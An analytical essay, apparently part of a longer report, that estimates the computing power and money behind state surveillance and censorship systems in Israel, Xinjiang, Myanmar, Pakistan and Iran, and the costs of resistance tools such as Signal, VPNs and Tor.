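Leaked documents that the Guardian reported in November 2026 show that an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to use Rekognition, Amazon's off-the-shelf image analysis service. Hindustan Times' *Israeli army uploaded over 3 million photos to Amazon's cloud platform* adds that the military was using the software to look for hostages as well as suspected militants.

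Face recognition works in two steps. A model first turns a face into a template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and a computer then compares that list with the templates of known people. If the model takes 25 billion operations per face, 3.5 million photographs take

3.5 million × 25 billion = 8.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP,

which is under four minutes' work for one data-centre chip at the speed assumed earlier. Small models use such chips badly, but even at a twentieth of the speed the job takes little more than an hour. The templates fill about seven gigabytes, so they would fit on a phone. At a tenth of a cent per image, roughly Amazon's public price, the whole batch would cost $3,500. A military source explained the choice of Amazon by the very large number of images that soldiers were collecting at checkpoints. That may explain the storage and the convenience of a finished product, but it can't have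 been the arithmetic. Israel had also been using Google Photos, a consumer app for sorting holiday pictures, to identify people in crowds and in drone footage.

Amazon could not have sold the military the names that go with the faces. UA.News' *Israel uploaded 3.5 million photos to Amazon for facial recognition* explains that Israel's control over the population registries of Gaza and the West Bank gave the department millions of identity-card photographs. Its records also cover relatives, property, work permits and checkpoint crossings. Without a register like that, the military would have a template of 512 numbers for each face but no name to attach to it.

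A large register also produces more mistakes. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search through 3.5 million photographs returns on average

3.5 million × 1/1,000,000 = 3.5 wrong faces.

Against a list of 5,000 wanted people, the average is 0.005 wrong alarms per scan, or one for every 200 people scanned. A checkpoint that scanned 50,000 people a day would still stop 250 of them by mistake. Stricter settings would reduce that number but miss more of the wanted people. The settings the military chose are not publicly known. IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* notes that the documents do not establish the accuracy thresholds, whether a person reviewed the matches, or whether Rekognition determined any particular arrest. The New York Times had earlier reported that Israeli systems sometimes wrongly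 identified civilians as militants.

City camera networks can split this work between the cameras and the data centre. The small detector from the earlier camera calculation needs 250 billion operations a second to process ordinary video at 25 frames a second, which a cheap chip inside the camera can handle. The camera can also compute the template and send that, at two kilobytes, instead of a picture. The comparison with the wanted list usually stays on a central server, because the list changes every day and the police don't want a copy in every camera. Older cameras send only video, so the data centre has to do all the work.

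Drones carry similar chips. When Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U attack drone in 2025, it found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computing module for robots that sells for hundreds of dollars. The module can recognise objects in flight without a radio link. The V2U is a battlefield weapon, so it is weak evidence about repression, but it does show that an armed machine can find targets without a data centre.

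In most cities, the number of cameras is a poor guide to how many have their images analysed by computer. Moscow had about 160,000 cameras in 2017, when the city's head of information technology told Bloomberg that adding face recognition to all of them would triple the network's annual budget of 5 billion roubles, then $86 million. The extra $172 million a year would have been about $1,075 per camera. The city chose to add face recognition selectively, and by early 2020 it was running live recognition on a large scale.

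Searching the video from Moscow's 160,000 cameras would cost much less now. If one data-centre chip can decode and search 100 video streams, the job would take 1,600 chips, a one-time cost of $64 million at $40,000 each. Much of the chips' work would be decompressing video, which doesn't require AI.

Public information about surveillance in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the state has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale, is mostly about spending. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, counted 11 projects worth $1.2 billion that went to the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The contracts also cover cabling, buildings and command centres, so their value can't be converted into a number of chips. The New York Times reported in 2020 that a computing centre in Urumqi, the regional capital, used Intel and Nvidia chips to process surveillance footage for the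 police. Those chips were good for their time but far slower than what a large AI company uses today, and the detentions had begun years earlier.

### From a match to a punishment

For a match to have consequences for a person, a system has to identify them, find their record, apply a rule to it, and then either withhold something they need or send someone to their door. AI helps most with identification, though sometimes the state can identify people without it.

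Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, and in March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission described how the state enforces this in cars. A police officer or approved volunteer who sees an uncovered woman in a car enters the number plate, place and time in an app called Nazer. The system then texts the car's registered owner, even if the owner wasn't in the car, to warn that the police may impound it if this happens again. Two ordinary databases supply the owner's identity and phone number. A camera could read the plate, but judging from a picture whether a passenger has covered her hair is harder for a machine, and the app leaves that task to people.

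Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a simpler method in June 2022. Several rural banks in the province had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the city to protest. During the pandemic, everyone needed a green health code on their phone to take a train or enter a building. Officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red for reasons unrelated to infection, and 871 of those depositors were not in Zhengzhou. Changing the codes took a list of names and access to a database, and station staff and doormen enforced the restrictions without knowing why the codes were red. The city punished five officials after a public outcry. The method worked only because everyone already had to show a code, and it stopped being available when China dropped the codes.

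In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging app, identified him, and stopped him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him in 2023. It accepted that the police had used face recognition, although he could not prove this directly because Russian law did not require officers to record its use. Without such a requirement, officers are also unlikely to record mistaken matches.

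Israeli soldiers in the West Bank use an app called Blue Wolf to identify people and check their records within seconds. According to 444, a soldier scans a person's face and sees the stored record, including whether the person is wanted. The soldier who does the scan is also there to make the arrest.

| Case | How the system identifies the person | What databases supply | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
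| Iran, headscarves in cars | Someone types in a number plate | The owner's name and phone number | Spot the woman, impound the car |
| Zhengzhou, health codes | A list of depositors | Each person's code | Choose the names, turn people away at doors |
| Moscow, metro arrest | Face recognition | Identity photographs | Find the pictures, make the arrest, hold the trial |
| West Bank, Blue Wolf | Face recognition | Personal record and wanted status | Scan the face, make the arrest |
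| Xinjiang, joint platform | Identity cards, phones, plates and faces | Registered address, travel, phone and household records | Visit, question, search the phone, detain |

The last row describes the most ambitious of the five systems. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits, and picks out people for the police to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the officers' phone app and published its findings in 2019. Many of the rules were simple comparisons between records. The system could flag someone for using a phone registered to another person, using an unusual amount of electricity, or leaving their home district without permission. Recognising faces and number plates takes AI, but a database from the 1990s could have checked electricity use. When someone was flagged, the app sent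 an officer to question them and, in some cases, search their phone for any of 51 tools treated as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for getting around internet blocks.

According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps that they called education and training centres, and criminally detained another 706. About ten million people lived in the area, so the platform flagged roughly one resident in 2,900 each day, more than three times the rate assumed in the earlier calculation for checking flagged messages. If each flag took one officer a day to check, the visits alone would occupy nearly 5,000 officers working five days a week. The region had enough officers to do this, as the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted around 100,000 advertisements for security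 jobs in Xinjiang in about a year.

The authorities locked up two-thirds of the people the platform flagged that week. This proportion doesn't measure the platform's accuracy, because officials were under pressure to fill the camps and no independent court examined whether the detainees had done anything wrong. It measures only how often officials acted on the flags.

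## Censorship systems in use

To punish someone for a post, the police have to find out who wrote it. A government can avoid some of that work by stopping the post from reaching readers. It can shut off the network, block chosen websites and apps, or have posts removed for their meaning. A shutdown takes almost no computing power, and blocking probably takes a few hundred ordinary servers in a country the size of Myanmar. Only judging meaning requires AI chips, and about a hundred could handle a very large platform.

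### Shutting the network off

Myanmar's military used the crudest method, shutting off the internet, on the day of its coup, 1 February 2021. According to Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by a covert group of activists, the internet provider Frontiir cut off service in Yangon, Mandalay and Naypyidaw on the army's orders. An engineer can do this by typing a few commands into equipment the provider already owns. Providers announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and if one withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet has no route to its customers. The army needed no computers of its own because it could give orders to the people who ran the providers.

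The same announcements can block a single service, but imprecisely. Days after the coup, another provider, Campana Mythic, announced 256 of Twitter's addresses as its own. Researchers cited by Justice For Myanmar think it meant only to drop its own customers' Twitter traffic. But the false announcement spread beyond Myanmar, and users in other countries lost access to Twitter too.

Shutdowns also hurt the government, since they cut off banks, shops and its own offices. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, blackouts hampered aid groups and people searching for relatives. Governments therefore have good reason to block more narrowly. Myanmar blocked Facebook on 3 February 2021 and Twitter and Instagram on 5 February, according to Human Rights Myanmar.

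Myanmar's internet providers could block websites with simple lists. OONI's *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar*, which draws on volunteers' measurements, found that before the coup providers mostly gave false answers when a device looked up a site's address. Afterwards they mostly blocked traffic to the address itself. Many websites can share one address, so this method also blocks sites the government doesn't object to.

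### Through the filter in Myanmar

To block one site without blocking neighbouring sites, a provider needs deep packet inspection, the examination of internet traffic in transit to identify, record or block it. The best evidence of how a national system does this comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells such systems abroad. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's own censorship system. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) describes about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a related state laboratory that became public on 11 September 2025. An archive of software packages makes up about 500 gigabytes of this. The research group InterSecLab, which had studied the documents for months before their release, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one other country it could not identify.

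Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, or TSG. When a Frontiir customer in Yangon tries to open a banned news site, the request travels through optical fibre to Frontiir's data centre, where an optical bypass protector taps the fibre. If the inspection equipment fails, the protector lets traffic bypass it.

The tapped traffic goes to inspection boxes labelled TSG-X. Even when a web page is encrypted, the phone normally sends the website's name unencrypted as it opens the connection. The box can compare that name with a list and break off the connection if it finds a match. Two core switches then pass records of the traffic to analysis servers, which store them in searchable form. Staff at the National Cyber Security Center set the blocking rules for every provider and collect the records from every site, working from command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw. The commands travel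 over a separate private network that is probably cut off from the internet.

Accounts differ on whether the boxes examine the traffic itself or a copy. Justice For Myanmar says they examine a mirrored copy, while Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* places TSG in the traffic's path. A box that receives only a copy can still break a connection by sending forged messages to both ends, but it can't slow the connection. In July 2022 Geedge showed officials how to slow YouTube on computers and phones, so at least some of the equipment probably sits in the path.

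Checking a website's name against a blocklist takes little computing power. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tried to connect to them from several countries. They found 3,131 that appeared to be blocked by name in Myanmar and 113,796 in Pakistan. At 25 bytes each, the Pakistani names would take up less than three megabytes, about as much as a photograph. The tests detected broken connections but could not identify whose equipment broke them. Actual blocklists are rare in the leak because Geedge treated them as customers' data.

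It takes more work to block virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 priority apps to block, including popular VPNs and the messaging app Signal. According to Lantern (2026), an AI-extracted index of the leaked files, Geedge used scripts to operate VPN apps automatically and record which servers they contacted. It tested the resulting blocklists for false alarms before sending them out. VPN companies can change servers, so somebody has to keep repeating this work, which requires staff and test phones but no language model.

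Encryption still hides the content. Geedge advertises that TSG can decrypt web traffic, but this normally works only if the user's device accepts a certificate from the interceptor. Kazakhstan told its citizens to install such a certificate in 2019, and the makers of the main browsers blocked it. When TSG can't decrypt a connection, it records metadata, which can include the mobile mast a phone is using. This lets the junta locate a subscriber even when it can't read their traffic.

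### How many machines a national filter takes

Justice For Myanmar counts TSG installations in 26 data centres belonging to 13 providers, and says they give the junta control over the activity of 33.4 million internet users. Wired, reporting on the leak, said 81 million connections were being monitored at one time. That is about 2.4 per user, which is plausible because a phone keeps several connections open even when nobody is using it. If the system stores a kilobyte of data about each connection, all 81 million take up 81 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one good server. Handling the volume of traffic is harder.

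The number of boxes is less certain than the number of sites. A fault report quoted by Lantern mentions 25 TSG-X boxes at the Yangon site of Mytel, one of the four national mobile operators. Another Lantern entry lists boxes numbered 25 and 26 there in August 2024. Justice For Myanmar independently confirms that Mytel had TSG in Yangon and that TSG-X boxes do the inspecting, but does not give a count per site. The count therefore rests on the two fault reports, which are consistent with each other but came from the same automated extraction.

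If all 26 data centres had 26 boxes each, the country would have 676. That is probably an overestimate, because most of the other providers are much smaller than Mytel. At an assumed $20,000 each, 676 boxes would cost $13.5 million. For comparison, *Shadows of control*, a set of slides on Amnesty International's investigation of Pakistan's firewall, cites media reports of an initial five billion rupees, or roughly $18 million.

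A rough calculation from the traffic gives a similar number. Suppose that at the busiest hour Myanmar's users average 100,000 bits a second each. Then

33.4 million × 100,000 = 3.3 trillion bits a second.

In 2022 researchers at Stanford presented Retina, software that can analyse about 100 billion bits a second on a single ordinary server. At that speed Myanmar would need 33 servers. Geedge's software does more with each connection and is less polished, so a tenth of that speed may be a fairer assumption, and Myanmar would then need about 330. The boxes at Mytel may have had little spare capacity. According to the fault report, all 25 had raised an alarm for missed packets, which usually happens when data arrives faster than the software can take it in.

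The figures from Kazakhstan are harder to use. InterSecLab's follow-up investigation, summarised in *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026), found that the Taiwanese manufacturer ADLINK shipped 1,708 network appliances to Geedge in 2019 and 2020, and that these ended up running TSG in Kazakhstan. Lantern lists a weekly traffic report of 14.66 petabytes and an average of 218 billion bits a second. These two figures agree if the report uses binary petabytes, which are 13 per cent larger than decimal ones.

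The traffic averages 128 million bits a second per appliance, less than many home connections can carry, but this average is not the appliance's capacity. Spread over roughly 18 million internet users, the traffic comes to about four gigabytes a month per person, which is very little for people who watch video on their phones, so the weekly report probably covered only part of the country's traffic. Some appliances may also have been spares or had other jobs.

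The type of hardware is clearer. ADLINK's appliance uses Intel Xeon processors, which belong to the x86 family found in most office computers and servers. The Chinese H3C servers that Amnesty traced to Pakistan are also a standard Intel model. Justice For Myanmar says only that Geedge supplied hardware assembled in China, so it is not certain which processor Myanmar's machines use. But for *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues rebuilt TSG from the leaked code and ran a copy, which suggests the software doesn't depend on special chips.

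They also found a link between the exported product and China's own system. Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, reports that TSG's behaviour matches one of the three known mechanisms by which the Great Firewall forges answers to address lookups. The code is poor. Geedge's engineers copied parts of it from third parties, and one update to the list of recognised apps made the core program restart. Faster chips would not fix such bugs, which could help people who write circumvention tools.

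### Judging what a post means

A filter in the provider's data centre can't screen posts on an encrypted platform because the encryption hides their content. The company that runs the platform can read them, and Chinese law makes it responsible for removing what the state forbids.

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 items for a language model that flags sensitive posts. A security researcher who writes as NetAskari found it in an unprotected database on a server belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu. The newest entries dated from December 2024. Under the instructions in the dataset, the model was to look for sensitive material about politics, social life and the military, and to give the highest priority to subjects such as pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which have led to protests in China. The dataset mentions Taiwan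 more than 15,000 times.

One item was the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a leader when he loses power. A keyword list can't catch this saying without also catching many posts about actual trees and monkeys. A language model might, if it has enough context to tell whether the writer is referring to a leader.

TechCrunch could not say which model the system used or who built it. Baidu rents servers to other companies, so the use of its server does not show that Baidu was involved. The dataset's stated purpose is "public opinion work", a phrase associated with official censorship and propaganda, so a government customer is plausible. It is not known whether any platform used the system or how often the model was right. The dataset is good evidence that someone in China was building such a tool by late 2024, but weak evidence that censorship already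 depended on it.

Building the tool would not have taken much computing power. If each item is 500 tokens long, the dataset contains 66.5 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the data with the four-billion-weight model from the earlier calculations takes

66.5 million × 4 billion × 6 = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or a little over an hour on one data-centre chip.

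Running the model takes more computing power. Suppose that a platform receives a billion posts a day and that the model reads 500 tokens for each, including its instructions. That is 500 billion tokens a day, which would require about 116 such chips and, at the token price used earlier, cost $18 million a year. If a check that needs less computing power clears 95 per cent of the posts first, six chips are enough for the rest. A platform might also need the better model for images and video, which would raise the number of chips considerably.

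Chinese companies combine censorship methods that need few resources with others that need many. China's national standard for the security of chatbots and similar services took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, developers should filter their training data with keywords, human spot checks and classifiers, which are models that only sort text into categories such as acceptable and forbidden. They should also have a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A chatbot should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions matters because a chatbot that refused everything political would be safe for the company but would annoy customers with ordinary questions about subjects such as history.

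The checks continue while the chatbot is running. In January 2025 Wired described how DeepSeek's app started to answer questions on forbidden subjects, then deleted the answers and apologised. A separate filter was evidently checking the text as the model produced it. People who ran the model on their own machines avoided that filter but still got refusals and official phrasing, which came from the model's training. In 2026 the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published a comparison using 145 questions about Chinese politics, which models from China refused to answer far more often than foreign models did. Building censorship into a model takes computing power once, during training, and adds none to each answer.

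Censorship filters can be small. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that sort text into safe and unsafe. The models have 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the smallest runs on a laptop. One version checks an answer token by token while another model is writing it. Qwen3Guard's categories include "politically sensitive topics", though Alibaba defines this mainly as false information about governments, history and public figures. A censor could retrain the model on a broader definition.

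*The party's AI*, a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes large Chinese platforms that use AI for most of the sorting and human reviewers for subtler material. If one post in a thousand on the imaginary platform needs human review, and each reviewer checks a thousand a day, the platform needs 1,000 reviewers on duty every day. In China, where labour is cheaper than in the United States, they might cost $10 million to $20 million a year, about as much as having the model read every post.

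### Would chip controls have stopped them?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Geedge had obtained ADLINK's appliances about two years earlier. The documented equipment in the traffic filters is ordinary networking hardware, and the suppliers changed several times.

| Country | Period | Equipment | Supplier's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Shipped 2019–2020 | ADLINK appliances | Taiwan |
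| Pakistan, older firewall | Before 2023 | Sandvine inspection equipment, Niagara fibre taps | Canada, United States |
| Pakistan, current firewall | From 2023 | H3C servers, reused Niagara taps, at first reused Sandvine hardware | China, United States, Canada |
| Myanmar | 2022–2024 | Geedge boxes | China |

Pakistan is the best test of sanctions because its old supplier, Sandvine, was sanctioned. In February 2024 the US government put Sandvine on a sanctions list for helping governments monitor and censor the web. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) dates Geedge's start in Pakistan to 2023, so the sanctions can't have caused the original switch, though they may have sped it up. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) describes Geedge as filling the gap that Sandvine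 left. The sanctions did lead Sandvine to promise to leave many undemocratic countries, and it came off the list in October 2024. Pakistan kept Sandvine's hardware, and Geedge ran new software on it.

Tom's Hardware reports that Geedge first used HP and Dell servers and moved to Chinese ones after sanctions. It credits this to the research group GFW Report, but Wu's article for that group doesn't mention it, and ADLINK's shipments don't fit a simple move from American to Chinese machines. The order of suppliers matters less than how easily Geedge could replace them. Censors can inspect traffic with the same servers that banks and universities buy, and censoring a whole country takes hundreds of them. To keep them from Geedge, exporters would have to control the entire server trade, and Geedge could still buy from H3C, which is in China.

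According to *Shadows of control*, Geedge's machines in Pakistan do not run without a licensing component from the French company Thales. The component checks that the customer has paid for the software. If Thales could disable it, the firewall might stop, but probably only briefly, because Geedge has its own source code and could write a different licence check.

Chip controls have more effect on systems that judge meaning, but the effect is still small. The billion-post platform needs about 116 data-centre chips, or several times as many older or Chinese-made ones. Controls can raise the cost of this hardware and slow the Chinese companies that train large models from scratch. They can't withdraw models that those companies have already published, and the smaller ones are enough for much of the sorting.

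The foreign clients depend on Geedge more for service than for chips. Myanmar's package included three years of monthly updates and visits by technicians, after which the ministry was supposed to buy further support with two engineers on site. The Jamestown Foundation notes that such updates can give foreign clients new features that Geedge first tested in China. Without updates, Myanmar could keep its equipment running for a while, but its lists of VPN servers would soon be out of date. Since the engineers and the updates come from China, Beijing is better placed than Washington to cut them off.

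## What resistance runs on

Opponents of a government need even fewer AI chips than its censors do, because most opponents rely on ordinary software that runs on phones and rented servers. This software stops working when nobody pays for the servers or when the state shuts down the network, and it can't protect someone whose unlocked phone the police already have.

### Private messages

When someone sends a message on Signal, their phone encrypts it with a key that only the sender's and recipient's phones hold. A recent phone can encrypt hundreds of millions of bytes a second, so encrypting a 200-byte message takes a tiny fraction of a second, even including the time to agree on a key.

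Anyone without the key would have to guess it. A key of 128 bits, a common minimum, has 2¹²⁸ or 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Suppose that a state took over the Colossus 2 data centre and that each of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents could try a trillion keys a second, which is generous. On average it would find the key after trying half of them:

1.7 × 10³⁸ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹²) = 1.1 × 10²⁰ seconds,

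which is more than three trillion years. One more bit in the key would double that, and the phone's owner would never notice the difference. A large enough quantum computer could find a short cut through the older methods of agreeing on keys, which would expose any encrypted messages that a state had kept. Signal has started to add protection against this, according to Whittaker and Lund (2023), in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, an account of the app's finances by its president and a colleague.

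Attacking the phone is much easier. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, and had installed spyware on some of them while questioning the owners. Informers don't need tools, since any member of a group chat can show it to the police. In March 2025 senior American officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group where they were discussing air strikes on Yemen, and he read their messages.

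Metadata is harder to hide than content. Whittaker and Lund say that Signal doesn't know who is writing to whom. But a phone company can usually see that a customer's phone is connecting to Signal, and in Xinjiang the police treated merely having such an app as suspicious. Signal also confirms each new user's phone number by sending a code by text message or phone call, so a state that controls the phone companies can see who is signing up or block the codes.

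### What it costs to run Signal

Those codes are also Signal's largest infrastructure cost. In November 2023, Whittaker and Lund put its total infrastructure costs at about $14 million a year.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Registration codes | $6 million |
| Servers | $2.9 million |
| Bandwidth | $2.8 million |
| Temporary storage | $1.3 million |
| Other services | $0.7 million |
| About 50 staff | $19 million |

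Signal's servers, bandwidth and storage together cost $7 million a year. CyberInsider's *Signal estimates operational costs to reach 50 million by 2025* reports 40 million monthly users without giving a source. If that is right, the computing costs about 18 cents per user per year. Signal spent $35.8 million in total in 2023, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation*, or about 90 cents per user. Whittaker and Lund expected Signal to need $50 million a year by 2025.

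Good engineers can make up for a shortage of servers. Signal lets people find out which of their contacts use the app without showing Signal their address book. At its peak, this feature needed nearly 600 servers and cost more than $2 million a year. Research on better algorithms, along with some new hardware, cut that to about ten servers, even though more people were using the feature.

Signal can't afford its own data centres, so it rents from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users keep their privacy because these companies can't read what passes through their machines. But the companies can still refuse service or have outages. When part of Amazon's cloud broke down in October 2025, Signal stopped working for many users. Signal's income is also precarious. In 2023, it received $22.7 million in contributions, about 63 per cent of its spending.

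### Getting round the blocks

If the state blocks Signal or a news site, people need a circumvention tool, such as a VPN, to reach it. Running one costs more than passing on short messages, because the operator pays for the bandwidth of everything users read or watch through it.

Many of the operators get their money from the Open Technology Fund (OTF), a nonprofit that the US Congress finances through the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees America's foreign broadcasters. USAGM's *OTF increases funding for circumvention tools to support 46 million monthly users*, a press release from 2024, lists among the recipients Psiphon, nthLink and Lantern, an app that shares its name with the index of Geedge's files. The tools OTF supports had 9 million monthly users in 2021 and 40 million by the time of the release. It puts the cost at about seven cents per user per month, so 46 million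 users cost

46 million × $0.07 × 12 = $39 million a year.

Signal pays $1.7 million a year for the 20 million gigabytes its calls use, or 8.5 cents a gigabyte. At that price, seven cents buys about 0.8 gigabytes, roughly an hour of video. The tools must get bandwidth more cheaply than Signal does or have users who watch very little. According to the release, operators would have to limit use if they lost the money. In September 2024 the White House also asked Google, Microsoft and other companies to help more Russians get the tools (The Moscow Times, *US Urges Big Tech to Boost Anti-Censorship Tools for Russians*, 2024).

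Tor avoids most of this bill by relying on volunteers. It passes each user's traffic through several computers, called relays, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. The Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials* gives its expenses for the year to June 2024 as $7.3 million. That figure excludes the time and money of the thousands of people who run relays. In recent years the network has carried very roughly 300 billion bits a second, or 1.2 billion gigabytes a year. Even at one cent a gigabyte, that bandwidth would cost $12 million a year, more than the Tor Project's total expenses.

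The US government supplied 35 per cent of Tor's revenue that year, down from 53.5 per cent two years earlier. OTF had no comparable funding from other sources. USAGM terminated OTF's grant on 15 March 2025. It reversed the decision twelve days later, after OTF had sued, but then withheld the payments for April, May and June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. A judge ordered USAGM to pay in June. Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency’s Payments* (2025) reported that he had to issue another order in November, for nearly $20 million.

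According to the November opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the delay made OTF unwilling to commit money to 61 contracts that were ready to sign. The contracts, worth $15 million, were for VPNs, new circumvention methods and ways to communicate during shutdowns. OTF had also stopped giving emergency help to groups under digital attack. In March 2026 the judge ruled that OTF had to receive $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). OTF confirmed in July that it had its full grant for fiscal 2025, which had ended the previous September.

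By then OTF had already been through another crisis. In February 2026 demand for VPNs in Iran reached 25 million users, but OTF had money for only 7.5 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Iran's internet goes dark as US agencies spar on VPN funding* (2026). US sanctions prevent Iranians from paying for the services themselves. At seven cents per user per month, serving the other 17.5 million would cost about $1.2 million a month, so the $10 million OTF requested would have lasted around eight months. Officials agreed that OTF should have the money but disagreed about how to send it. OTF's president warned that she might have to cut off millions of users within a week. She was asking for money when she said this, and her warning doesn't establish how many people lost access.

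Private donors haven't come close to filling the gap. After the 2025 cuts, Tor led a crowdfunding campaign that raised just over $200,000 for ten tools, according to TechRadar's *Tor Project proved a crowd of small givers can bankroll internet freedom*. At OTF's price, that sum would support 46 million users for less than two days. Afonso (2026), in *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*, reports $3.85 million in grants to 14 nonprofits over two years, an average of $137,500 a year each.

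### Nepal and Iran

Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Signal and Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The internet stayed on, so people could still use VPNs. Young Nepalis already angry about corruption protested in the streets on 8 September, and police shot dead 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

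Protesters then debated who should lead the country in a Discord group of more than 100,000 members, run by a local charity called Hami Nepal. They favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, and she became interim prime minister on 12 September, after the army and the president held talks with protest leaders in person. If 100,000 members each sent 50 messages of 200 bytes a day, one day's messages would take up one gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone.

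The protesters owned none of the infrastructure. Discord is an American company that can read its users' text messages and close any group. The blocking didn't last long enough to test whether the group could have survived months of pressure. Karki won the group's poll with fewer than 8,000 votes, and nobody could check that they all came from Nepalis or that each person had voted only once. The group worked as a place to argue, but its vote mattered only because the army and the president were prepared to deal with the protesters.

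Iran went much further than Nepal. It began a complete internet blackout on 8 January 2026 to stop protesters from sharing information, according to a letter from four U.S. senators (2026). The companies that run Iran's cables and mobile masts answer to the state, and a VPN is useless on a phone that can't reach any server abroad.

An earlier shutdown, during the war with Israel in June 2025, was less thorough. The senators write that a limited number of Iranians stayed online through American-supported tools and sent out videos that contradicted the government. They call this access "decisive", but they were writing to ask for more funding, and the source they cite is an opinion column in the New York Post. The videos show that some people got through, but not that their access was decisive.

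Satellite internet doesn't depend on the state's cables. Starlink, run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, connects a small dish directly to satellites. Iranians had smuggled in many of these dishes before the blackout. If there were 50,000 and ten people shared each one, half a million people could connect, in a country of about 90 million. The state can jam the signal, and a 2025 law lets courts imprison people for using the equipment. SpaceX can also switch off the service, so users depend on a single company, as the Israeli military did when it rented storage from Microsoft. Free Malaysia Today notes that Starlink users still need VPNs to help hide their internet addresses.

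Phones can also pass messages to one another by Bluetooth, without any network. Tens of thousands of people in Nepal downloaded Bitchat, an app that does this, during the protests. Each hop covers only tens of metres, so such an app can work in a crowded square but not between two cities. OTF wanted to pay for better tools of this kind, but the contracts for them were among those it could not sign in November 2025, about six weeks before Iran's blackout. Even if OTF had signed them that summer, the new tools might not have been ready in time.

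### What activists do with AI

Activists use AI mostly for small jobs. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, collects examples. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, a group of media organisations used two AI-generated newsreaders so that real journalists didn't have to show their faces. The human rights group HURIDOCS uses AI to sort evidence of abuses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University searched over 250,000 YouTube comments for hate speech during the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar. If a language model read 500 tokens for each comment, including instructions, the job would cost about $12.50 at ten cents per million tokens.

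Some of his examples have little to do with AI. He writes that Signal uses AI to keep messages secure, but its encryption is ordinary mathematics, and Whittaker and Lund don't mention AI among the things that protect messages. He also lists Amnesty's Mobile Verification Toolkit, which looks for known traces of spyware on a phone. It mainly compares the phone's records with a list, which a laptop can do.

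Leaked files suit language models better, because there are often too many for a small team to read. Someone used AI to extract the index of the Geedge leak that supplied some of the figures on Myanmar's firewall. A gigabyte of plain text is about 250 million tokens, which a cheap model can read once for around $25. A person still has to check the results against the original documents, since a model can misread a table or mistake two machines for one.

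People have mapped cameras largely by hand. In a project that began in 2021, about 7,000 Amnesty volunteers searched street-level photographs of New York and found more than 25,000 cameras. DeFlock, a public map started in 2024, collects people's reports of number-plate readers beside American roads. New York has roughly 45,000 road junctions. Using a model to check four pictures of each, at 1,000 tokens a picture, would take 180 million tokens and cost $18. The model would probably miss many small cameras, so volunteers would still have to check a sample.

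People with a map of the cameras still have to walk past some of them. Cevallos describes how protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and lasers against face recognition in 2019, and notes reports that the police still used AI to help identify and arrest some of them. Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop tools that scramble a face in real time on a phone, or wearable patterns that confuse cameras. They concede that such tools can break whenever the state updates its models. A user would have no warning that the tool had stopped working.

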